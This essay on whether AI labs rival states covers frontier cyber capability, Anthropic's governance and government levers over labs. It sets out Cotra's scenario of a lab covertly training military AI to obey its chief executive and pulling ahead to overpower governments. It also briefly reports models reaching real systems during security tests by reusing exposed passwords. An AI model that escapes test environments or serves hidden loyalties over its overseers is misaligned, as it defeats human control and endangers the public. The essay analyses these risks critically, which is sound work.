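Adam Segal, who directs the Council on Foreign Relations' programme on digital policy, argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that the ability to develop new models and the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses lie mainly with AI labs. He says this makes the labs "indispensable partners for states" and also "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right". The same knowledge explains both roles, because officials who depend on a lab's expertise are badly placed to challenge the lab.

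Segal thinks the labs could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt or constrain governments' rules. He thinks they could also cut a weaker state off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over tax or content moderation. He gives no case of an AI lab doing this, but Meta has done something similar to two rich countries. It blocked news on Facebook in Australia for about a week in 2021 while Parliament considered making it pay publishers, and the government amended the bill. In 2023 it removed news from its platforms in Canada over a similar law.

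Segal treats superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, as a separate matter. A lab that had it might be able to seize power by launching cyberattacks or building new weapons, but a lab would not need superintelligence to cut off a small country.

He thinks Washington needs a "productive and predictable balance of power" with the labs, and he cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as evidence that none exists. He advises US officials to build strong relations with the companies and avoid overstepping, because foreign customers who see the government bullying a lab may stop trusting American AI. By contrast, he has little doubt that the Communist Party is in charge in China. If he is right, sending a separate ambassador to a Chinese lab would achieve little, and the case for treating AI companies as powers applies mostly to American ones.

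Companies have also taken on some of the work of intelligence agencies. *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) cites a report in which Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iranian plot to use its Claude model to target US Navy warships. This is better evidence of geopolitical influence than Newman's comparison of the chipmaker Nvidia's market value with Germany's annual output. That comparison is weaker because it sets what investors would pay for all of Nvidia's future profits against what Germany produces in one year.

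### Lunch at Évian

On 17 June 2026 the leaders of the G7 had lunch with AI executives in Évian-les-Bains, France. Donald Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Emmanuel Macron, the host, sat beside Anthropic's Dario Amodei. According to Axios' *New global order* (2026), Altman held bilateral meetings with many of the heads of state. Altman, Amodei and a Meta executive each posed with Macron in front of the French flag, in the chair normally used by a visiting president or prime minister. Axios concluded that the companies were "now the equivalent of nation-states".

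*AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that the guests included the leading labs as well as Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. Every G7 country therefore had a company present, which looks at least as much like industrial policy as diplomacy. Attendance alone does not show that a company is a power in its own right.

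The format also had a precedent, a 2011 session with internet executives, also in France. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, calls the new session the second formal one between G7 leaders and company representatives in the group's 52 years. Kirton still considers it highly significant, because no G7 leader was an expert on AI and Anthropic's Mythos model had shocked all of them by exposing weaknesses in their cyber security.

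The executives did not ask to be treated as sovereigns. Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Altman wanted an international forum to set standards for testing models. He told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," and added that OpenAI was an American company and would be subject to American law.

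Such modesty can still serve a company's interests. In Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, warned that American firms could become unassailable in other countries by owning the standards. The lunch produced no binding commitments, but Macron announced a platform on which democracies would work out standards, with a meeting of ministers planned for September. Mensch also said that nobody had directly raised the suspension of Anthropic's models, although it had cut off the citizens of every leader at the table five days earlier.

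On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held "almost unlimited power" over where AI was heading. The News International's *UN rights chief names 4 AI giants* (2026) reported that he would write to AI companies directly instead of going through governments first. He also asked the countries that host AI infrastructure to agree on red lines and independent verification, so he evidently thought letters to companies would not be enough.

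Many foreign policy experts expect the labs' influence to grow. Brandt and Segal surveyed 362 of them for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, finishing the day before the Évian lunch. Nearly 70% thought that frontier labs would gain more political leverage from AI than any other nonstate actors. The question compared labs only with other nonstate actors, so the result does not show that the experts expected labs to match states. The sample also leaned heavily towards North America, where 84% of those who gave a location were based.

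### How a company might overpower a state

A seat at lunch is a long way from being able to defeat an army. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes how the leading AI company might get that far:

1. Countries come to depend on AI for protection from other people's AI. Software developers already need it to find and fix flaws before attackers' AI exploits them, and Cotra expects police forces and armies to become just as dependent.
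2. AI takes over much of the work of AI research, which then speeds up enormously.
3. A company that is a few months ahead when this happens pulls far ahead in capability. Eventually neither human institutions nor its rivals' AI can defend against its systems.
4. The police and armed forces then have to rely on that one company. Alternatively, it sells its best AI to nobody and uses it to develop advanced weapons.

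A small lead can grow in this way even if the rivals never slow down. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another when AI makes its research ten times faster. The second lab reaches the same point three months later, but by then the leader has done research that would previously have taken another 30 months. The labs are still three months apart, but the gap in capability is ten times as large and will keep growing if research continues to accelerate.

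The calculation assumes that the second lab learns nothing from the first. But the second lab might steal the leader's weights, hire its researchers or train its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation). The leader might also run short of chips for experiments, however many AI researchers it had. In Brandt and Segal's survey, 54% of experts expected dozens of states and other actors to be able to develop frontier AI by 2035, and 46% expected only two or three. Most respondents aged 35 to 49 expected the capability to stay concentrated, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

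The argument that a large technical lead would give a company power over the state is weaker still, because it requires the government to do very little while the lead grows. Cotra fears that if the military depends on a company's AI, the company might secretly train it to obey its chief executive, in effect filling the government with double agents. For this to work, the armed forces would have to hand essential tasks to one supplier, keep no alternative and fail to notice whose orders the AI followed. A company that developed its own weapons instead would need factories, materials and test sites, probably all on the territory of a government that could send in the police.

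A commenter on Cotra's article thought partial or full nationalisation of AI companies was much more likely. A week after she published, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to one of its models, which gives the commenter's view some support. But Anthropic was already selling that model, and Amazon's researchers had reported a problem with it. Officials might have no such warning about a model that a lab used only internally, so Cotra's argument is much stronger if a lab can hide how far ahead it is.

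Cotra would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, so that no lab could keep a much stronger one to itself. The drawback is that this would give more people access to dangerous capabilities, which Anthropic was trying to avoid when it limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations. She would also require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to verify both. Cotra is less keen on trying to keep several companies at a similar level, since a closer race would leave each less time for safety work.

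She thinks private companies "should not have the power of nation states", and she does not recommend diplomacy with a company that has it. If her prediction is right, governments would need to act before a lab became strong enough to bargain with them as an equal.

### Who decides inside a lab

A government that negotiates with a lab needs to know who can make commitments on the lab's behalf. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it set out an unusual voting structure, which Fortune described that month. Public shareholders get almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share, which they hold through a separate company they own.

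Other investors can never outvote that share, however many shares they buy. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing their special vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

A foreign envoy would therefore probably talk to Amodei, the chief executive and one of the seven founders. Amodei would answer to a board that the trust had mostly chosen, and the founders would decide many shareholder votes. This helps a negotiator, because impatient investors could not vote down a promise by Anthropic to delay a dangerous model. However, it also means that almost nobody outside a small circle can remove the people making the decisions.

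### Countries with a vote but no lab

Kenya, one of the guests at the G7 summit, has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as the United States and could block a decision on cyber security in the Global Mechanism by itself. It could not use either power to obtain a frontier model. Most countries are in the same position, and Bremmer and Suleyman wrote in 2023 that these countries' access would depend on their relations with a few rich companies and states.

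A deal with an American AI lab cannot guarantee a country access to the lab's models against Washington's wishes, as it could if the lab were an independent power. If Kenya had signed an agreement with Anthropic that guaranteed its hospitals access to Fable 5, Anthropic would have had to break it on 12 June 2026. *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), an opinion article by Ross Douthat in The Straits Times, argues that if economies come to depend on models made and regulated in America, the US government will control the on-off switch. A direct deal could still help with the price, support for local languages or where the lab stores data.

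Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded to the order by saying his country needed to "build out and diversify". Earlier that month Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) likewise argues from past cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. Pooling their money may not be enough, though. Segal doubts that they could ever catch up if frontier models keep needing huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI begins to improve itself.

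Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, suggests that the right strategy depends on how fast the frontier moves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. The harshest combination is fast progress with a large gap, which Winter-Levy calls "Chokepoint World", because the United States would then have the means and the motive to ration the best systems. If the gap is small, a country can rely more on cheap models and focus on using them.

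Since nobody knows which future will arrive, Winter-Levy advises governments to keep their options open and look for something in the AI supply chain that others cannot do without. The best-known example is the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines used to make the most advanced chips. Cutting the Dutch off from AI could therefore be costly for American firms. But this leverage is limited, because ASML's machines contain American parts and the Dutch government has restricted their export to China under pressure from Washington.

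Most poor countries have no equivalent of ASML. Their best protection may be open-weight models, which nobody can switch off once a country has its own copy and the chips to run it. These models are behind the frontier, though estimates of the gap vary. In mid-2026 the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own tests suggested about two, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*. Most respondents to Brandt and Segal's survey thought that the Global South would become a major player in AI only if the technology shifted towards smaller models that need less energy, and not through new alliances or clever diplomacy.

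Direct dealings between labs and the most powerful governments could leave everyone else with even less say. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that governments of the Global South could only watch in September when AI executives and Trump signed a "morally binding" statement on how the labs would police themselves. The UN is slow, but it at least gives countries such as Kenya a seat.

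### No army, territory or taxes

An AI lab has no soldiers, governs no territory and cannot tax anyone. *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (Walt, 2021) made this reply to the technopolar argument when that argument first appeared. Governments grant companies their privileges, including limited liability, and can cut them off from what they need. Huawei suddenly could not buy chips because a government had blocked the sales.

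Drezner argued in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing* (2022) that companies usually give way when governments press them. China would not let TikTok's owner sell its algorithm to an American buyer, and the United States restricted chip sales to China even though this hurt Apple and Intel. He accepts that technology companies have some independent effect on world politics but calls the idea of treating them as states "bonkers".

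Bremmer names the East India Company as an earlier firm with great geopolitical influence. It had powers that AI labs lack. It governed much of India, collected taxes there and had an army larger than Britain's own. Parliament still took its territories away in 1858, which supports the view that states can overrule even very powerful companies.

However, Walt and Drezner were mainly writing about social media and consumer technology. A government can defend its country without Facebook, but it may not be able to do so without frontier AI. The analyst Emanuele Rossi, in an article summarised by Free Press Journal, argues that states still have political authority and control of military force but depend on technology that they often neither develop nor own. This gives the labs real bargaining power but not independence, because a government that cannot do without a company has a strong reason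 to take control of it.

Competition weakens each lab further. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within months of one another for the last couple of years, so a country that one of them refuses can usually try another. A state that expels an ambassador does not risk losing customers to a rival in this way. But competition gives foreign customers little protection from the US government, which can give orders to all three companies.

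Even if the labs had more power, that alone would not be a reason for governments to treat them as equals. Under the usual legal test, from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a state has a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. OpenAI might claim only the capacity to enter into relations. War on the Rocks' *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* argues that big technology companies already take the privileges of state-like power without accepting the responsibilities. Higher status could make this worse. Courts generally refuse to judge a foreign state's acts of government, but they routinely hear cases against foreign companies. A small country that wanted to hold a lab to its word might therefore do better with an ordinary contract than with a treaty the lab had signed as a sovereign. If the lab broke the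 contract, the country could sue for damages, unless the terms excused the lab for obeying its own government.

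## Does decisive capability sit with states in cyber and with companies in AI?

How much a small country should concede to get a lab's help depends on whether the lab has something the country cannot get elsewhere. The usual account is mostly right that companies hold decisive capability in frontier AI, but the claim that states hold it in cyber security was too simple even before AI models became good at hacking. Since April 2026, the strongest models have been both frontier AI and cyber capabilities.

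### How far states lead in attack

Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is still the best evidence that states lead in attack. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel. The worm exploited four zero-days, which a rich company could have bought. But its makers also had to learn exactly what equipment Iran had installed and get the worm into a plant with no internet connection. A company would have struggled to do this, and its directors would have risked prison, whereas the people who built Stuxnet presumably had their governments' authorization.

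Governments seldom admit to such operations. In June 2022, however, the head of US Cyber Command, General Paul Nakasone, confirmed that the United States had conducted offensive operations in support of Ukraine, according to Saalman's *Developments in governance of cyberspace*, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Nakasone did not reveal what the operations had achieved.

Google's yearly count of zero-days attackers have used is the closest thing to a regular measurement. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, Google could link 42 of them to a type of attacker. Commercial spyware vendors accounted for 18, state espionage groups for 15 and financially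 motivated criminals for nine. Chinese groups used at least ten of the 15 linked to states.

This was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to state espionage groups. The margin is small, and some of the attributions are only probable. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* reports 15 firm attributions to vendors and 12 to states.

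The vendors' customers are mostly governments, so the count doesn't show that companies have overtaken governments. A vendor finds or buys the flaws and builds the tool, and a police force or intelligence agency chooses whose phone to break into. Google counts the vendors and their customers together. Adding the vendors' 18 zero-days to the espionage groups' 15 shows that 33 of the 42 (79%) served states or firms that sell mainly to states. The count is therefore better evidence that more governments can now attack than that governments have lost their lead.

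The count also includes only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed, so it probably misses the most careful attackers and any flaw that an agency is saving for later. Charrier and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount attacks on equipment such as routers, which state groups favour and which usually cannot run detection software. They could not attribute 48 of the 90. Each flaw also counts once, whether an attacker used it to read one dissident's messages or to enter hundreds of companies.

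### Spyware vendors, brokers and contractors

A government that rents its hacking tools from a company can lose access to them if the contract ends, a risk it would not face with tools it had built itself. In 2025, contracts between the Israeli spyware firm Paragon and the Italian government ended after reports that Paragon's product had been used against an Italian journalist. The two sides disagree about who ended them.

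Spyware vendors also make it harder for states to keep a capability to themselves. *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, by Google's analysts, describes a set of flaws that together gave an attacker full control of an iPhone. From November 2025, several vendors and suspected state groups used them in separate campaigns against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. A tool this widely held is still dangerous to its victims, but it gives none of its holders an advantage over the others.

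Brokers supply much of the market for software flaws, buying them from the researchers who find them and reselling them. In 2023 a Russian broker, Operation Zero, publicly offered up to $20 million for a set of flaws that would let an attacker take over a phone, and said it sold only to Russian organisations. Few researchers would earn as much from the software's maker, so a government with money can buy flaws that its own staff could not have found.

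Contractors do some of the hacking for states. Documents leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a private Chinese company, showed that it had broken into foreign governments' systems for China's police and intelligence agencies. US prosecutors later alleged that i-Soon sometimes stole data on its own initiative and looked for an agency to buy it. i-Soon's work can fairly be called a state capability, but in the cases prosecutors described, the company chose the targets.

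The United States uses contractors too. Trenchant, part of the defence company L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the US government and close allies. In October 2025 its former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of such tools and selling them to a Russian broker. The government can also lose tools itself, as it did when the NSA's Windows tool leaked eight years earlier, but each contractor adds people who could steal them.

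Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to restrain this trade. In April 2025 more than 20 states endorsed its voluntary code of practice, under which governments should use commercial hacking tools lawfully, supervise those who use them, and control their export. Israel, home to several leading vendors, did not endorse the code at its launch. Directing such a code at states makes sense because they regulate the vendors and are also their best customers. For the same reason, a signatory may not want the market to shrink very much.

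Punishing individual vendors has had limited success. In 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on Intellexa, the maker of the Predator spyware. In December 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted* reported that Intellexa was still exploiting zero-days and that vendors in general "continue to operate unimpeded".

### Where the 85% figure comes from

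The other half of the usual claim about cyber security is that companies own most of what attackers target. Officials often say that the private sector owns about 85% of critical infrastructure. The White House's *National Strategy for Homeland Security* said in 2002 that the private sector controlled 85% of America's infrastructure, but did not explain how this figure was calculated. The 9/11 Commission repeated the number in 2004, and officials have used it in speeches ever since. No published calculation behind it is known.

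It is unclear what the figure is 85% of. Someone could count facilities, add up their value or count the people who depend on them, and the answers would differ. American companies own most of the telephone networks, for example, but public bodies supply most of the tap water. The figure also covers only the United States. France owns its main electricity company outright, and state firms run China's power grid and telephone networks. Private firms do own a great deal of important infrastructure in the United States, but putting their share at 85% is falsely precise.

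Who owns the buildings and cables is also a poor guide to who can stop an attack. A publicly owned hospital may run Windows, but only Microsoft can write patches for Windows. Charrier and colleagues found that 43 of the 90 zero-days in 2025 were in products for businesses and other organisations. About half of those 43 were in security and networking equipment. The companies that make these products can fix them in a way no government can.

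State attackers seem to understand this. Charrier and colleagues describe a Chinese espionage campaign that targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, which the hackers could search for new flaws. If so, a strong state was stealing from companies to maintain its ability to attack.

### What companies could give or withhold in Ukraine

When Russia's invasion threatened Ukraine's survival in February 2022, companies helped protect the country's data and computer systems. Amazon immediately began sending rugged storage devices, which ministries, schools and companies used to copy data to computers abroad. By June they had moved more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes), according to Saalman. A missile strike on a ministry's servers would then no longer destroy the only copy of its records. Cisco's security researchers helped Ukrainian agencies respond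 to attacks, and Google, Cloudflare, ESET and others provided free or additional protection.

Microsoft had information that the US government wanted its allies to have. When the company found new malware in Ukraine, a senior White House official asked it to consider sharing the details with Poland, the Baltic states and others, because she feared it would spread to their banks. But Microsoft also relied on the state. In April 2022, it needed a US court order to take over seven internet domains that a Russian hacking group had used.

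Companies could also refuse. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked cryptocurrency exchanges to block all Russian users, but Binance would block only people on sanctions lists. He also asked ICANN to act against Russia, but it declined, saying that punishing part of the internet was outside its mission. Oracle and SAP reportedly agreed when he asked them to stop doing business in Russia.

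Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, was the hardest to replace. Other governments paid for many of Ukraine's terminals, but SpaceX ran the satellites and could decide where the terminals worked. In the best-known case, Musk refused to extend the service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX disputed the report. In February 2026 SpaceX used the same power to help Ukraine. It worked with the Ukrainian government to restrict the service to approved terminals, which cut off many that Russian troops had been using.

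Starlink comes closest to the definition of a decisive capability, because Ukraine had no comparable substitute and could not stop SpaceX from refusing service. The help with computer security was valuable but easier to replace, since several firms offered similar services. None of the companies is known to have attacked Russian networks on Ukraine's behalf. The American government did that, so the old division, in which states attacked while companies defended and repaired networks and provided connections, held up fairly well in 2022.

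### Chips, models and money

Capability in frontier AI is usually measured by computing power, leading models and spending. The United States had about 75% of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China had 15%, according to Segal, who counts clusters by location rather than owner. A separate 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that companies owned about 80% of the performance they could identify, up from 40% in 2019. Their data covered only a minority of the world's AI computing and would miss any secret government cluster.

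The company that owns the chips is often not the one that trains the model. Grogan (2026) notes in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that by the end of 2024 Amazon had promised $8 billion to Anthropic and had become its "primary cloud and training partner". Amazon could therefore interrupt Anthropic's work without asking any government. Saying that companies hold the capability can obscure how much they depend on each other.

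Segal reports that the United States produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. His source, Stanford University's AI Index, found that industry produced nearly 90% of that year's notable models. Such a count gives the best model the same weight as the fortieth best, and it leaves out any model that a lab or government has not made public. But no government is known to have trained a general-purpose model that competes with those of the leading labs.

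The gap between government and private investment is widest in the spending figures, but these are also the least comparable. The US government invested roughly $3.3 billion in nondefence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, whereas American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The ratio is about 33 to one, but the figures cover different periods. The government figure also leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, the parts of government most likely to want a decisive capability. The private figure includes money for companies that only use AI, and may leave out much of what companies such as Google spend on their own data centres.

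Segal quotes a more useful comparison by researchers at OpenAI, who wrote in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budgets of "nearly every country in the world". The United States is the obvious exception, and it could probably afford its own frontier programme. But besides funding the programme, a government would have to hire people whom the labs pay extremely well and get chips that the labs have already ordered.

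These measures show that companies built and own the leading systems, but all of them leave out a government's legal power over the owners, so they can't be used to judge whether those companies could refuse an order.

### How far open-weight models trail

Withholding a model keeps its capability from others only until someone publishes the weights of an equally good one. Britain's AI Security Institute found in its 2025 tests that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier on cyber security tasks. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that by mid-2026 the gap had narrowed to about four months and the open models did the same work at a fraction of the cost.

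The institute warned that its estimate covered progress only up to February 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered unusually large gains in April, and that it did not know whether open-weight developers could match those gains as quickly. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months, so it may have widened again.

A lag of the same number of months also leaves a larger capability gap when progress is faster. In February the institute estimated that the length of the cyber security tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length here is the time a human expert would need. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about 55% as long, and one six and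 a half months behind can handle tasks about 38% as long. Newer models have since beaten the projection, which would make the gap larger.

Whether a lab's lead is decisive depends on the target. A model half as capable as the leading one may fail against a well-defended bank but still be enough to break into a hospital that has not installed its updates. The lead therefore matters most against the best-defended targets, which are also the ones states care most about.

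A lead of a few months can still give defenders a useful head start, but the lab has to keep advancing to renew it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic, a private company, announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

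Anthropic reported those two flaws to the software's maintainers, who fixed them. It kept the details of many others secret until the makers of the affected software could fix those too. For a time, the company may have known about a larger number of serious unpatched flaws than any intelligence agency, although only the agencies could check. The NSA had handled its Windows flaw very differently, but it wanted to use that flaw, whereas Anthropic could gain customers and goodwill by helping to fix what its model found.

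Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It chose 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, the chipmaker Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase, several security firms and the non-profit Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners were to use the model for defence and share what they learned.

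All 11 launch partners are based in the United States, and one of them, Google, competes with Anthropic in frontier AI. Anthropic said it was discussing the model's capabilities with US officials, but it did not suggest that any public body had chosen the partners. The selection was defensible, because repairing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects users everywhere. But it left foreign governments relying on an American company's judgement about who most needed protection. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work.

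In June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The delay now came after flaws were found, in checking reports, writing patches and getting people to install them, much of which Anthropic could not do for its partners.

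In October, Anthropic replaced its single list with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply. It still vets the users of its strongest cyber models. Mythos Preview cost participants $25 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) once their credits ran out, while a successor costs $8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The newer model is also more capable.

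Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute give some independent support for Anthropic's claims. The institute had built The Last Ones, a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, also Anthropic's, averaged 16. The network was small and weakly defended, so the result did not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-run company.

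Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic could still decide who used Mythos Preview, but it no longer controlled access to that level of capability. The institute sees hacking ability increasingly as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If that is right, a lab that wants to sell the best programming assistant will develop a strong cyber capability whether or not it intends to.

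### The Zero Energy test

The British institute then built a much harder test called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weak route that the builders had left on purpose.

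On 1 December, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
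| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successful runs | – | – |

A fault in the institute's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in many headlines was the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. During the test, both Astra models did original security research, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

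Several conditions favoured the models, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute tested them without the safeguards OpenAI applies for the public. The network had automated defences but no security team watching or responding. The institute also gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold, though without any passwords.

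The result is also harder to interpret because the network had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most companies' networks, so a model had fewer ways in but also less to search. The test did not measure whether a model could avoid detection or do lasting damage. The institute plans separate tests for attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start from an existing foothold. It also warns that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", because the test cannot measure how much more a model can do once it passes every time.

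The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber security. A model reaches this level if it can build working attacks on many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI set that definition, but a government body used its own experiment to check the company's judgement.

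*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class, so GPT-6 Astra, though a large advance, still failed against the best-protected targets. These results do not show what the newer GPT-6.2 Astra could do.

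The Zero Energy test also complicates the idea that states hold the strongest means of attack. OpenAI owned the models and let a British government body use them at full strength before GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale. The NCSC's experts understood the defences well enough to review the network, but the institute had expected the network to last much longer than it did. OpenAI therefore controlled the dangerous capability, although the state could better judge how serious the danger was.

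### What attackers are actually using

Real attacks have changed less than the tests might suggest. In September the NCSC's head of security architecture warned that AI was helping attackers more than defenders, but attacks had not yet risen on a scale comparable to the record number of patches (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By 24 November the agency had seen "a marked rise" in attacks assisted by AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, these attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the AI agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

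Many of these attackers used cheap open-weight models or bought access to closed models from illegal resellers. Neither group would be on a lab's list of approved customers. The labs' control over their strongest models may therefore matter greatly for attacks on well-defended targets but do little to prevent ordinary crime.

AI labs own their models but do not always predict or control what they do in tests. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

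Companies are doing most of the defensive work. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Intelligence agencies may have had some of those flaws in their secret collections. If so, AI is giving companies a new advantage and also weakening one that states already had.

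### What secret state programmes could hide

All this evidence is public, and governments keep their best capabilities secret. Grogan argues that a classified branch of AI, with different data and rules, is separating permanently from the commercial one, and that outsiders will be unable to measure it. He also argues that training ever larger models no longer gives the leading labs a lasting advantage, which is hard to reconcile with the large gains they made later in 2026. But his point about measurement is sound, because a count of public models leaves out secret ones.

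A government could further train a lab's model, or an open-weight one, on classified records of past operations and run it on its own computers, and few outsiders would know. It could also use a commercial model to find flaws and keep them secret, and they would not appear in Google's count until somebody detected an attack that used them. Theft of a model's weights would be just as hard to detect, since the lab would still have its own copy.

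Training a rival to the leading models from scratch would be much harder to hide. The government would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, a large supply of electricity and many researchers, whose former colleagues would notice their absence. Such a project would be more likely to come to light in the United States, where the labs and chip suppliers are public companies or attract constant press attention, than in China, where the state can more easily keep it quiet.

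Segal notes that the US military was using Claude in its operations in Iran even as the Pentagon was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. This suggests, indirectly, that Washington had no equal substitute in early 2026. If the Pentagon had a secret model of the same quality, it would have had little reason to keep using a product from a company it was trying to punish, though it may have lacked time to switch.

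The answer for AI would change if a government turned out to have trained a model as good as the best commercial ones without the labs' help. Proof that a government had a copy of a lab's weights would matter less, because the copy would be outdated within months unless the lab kept supplying newer weights.

For cyber security, the most informative test would have commercial models attack a network defended by a live security team, with no initial access. If the models still succeeded nearly every time, a few companies would own the best general-purpose means of attack, and states' lead would mainly be their spies, patience and legal permission to attack. If the models failed, skilled human operators would still have an important advantage, and most of them work for governments or their contractors.

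The institute also expects to test other labs' models. If an open-weight model solved Zero Energy, neither its developer nor any government could withdraw the capability, and anyone with enough chips could use it.

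## Can governments command the AI companies on their territory?

A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, and a government may be able to order the developer to do so. Any treaty on frontier AI would depend on governments having that power. In 2026 the US government tried to command Anthropic twice, with very different results.

### The levers and how they work

Procurement is the mildest form of pressure, since a lab can always turn the business down. An agency can refuse to buy a lab's models unless the lab accepts its terms, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". The Pentagon is a customer of all the leading American labs. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an "intimate relationship" between the military and OpenAI,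 Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

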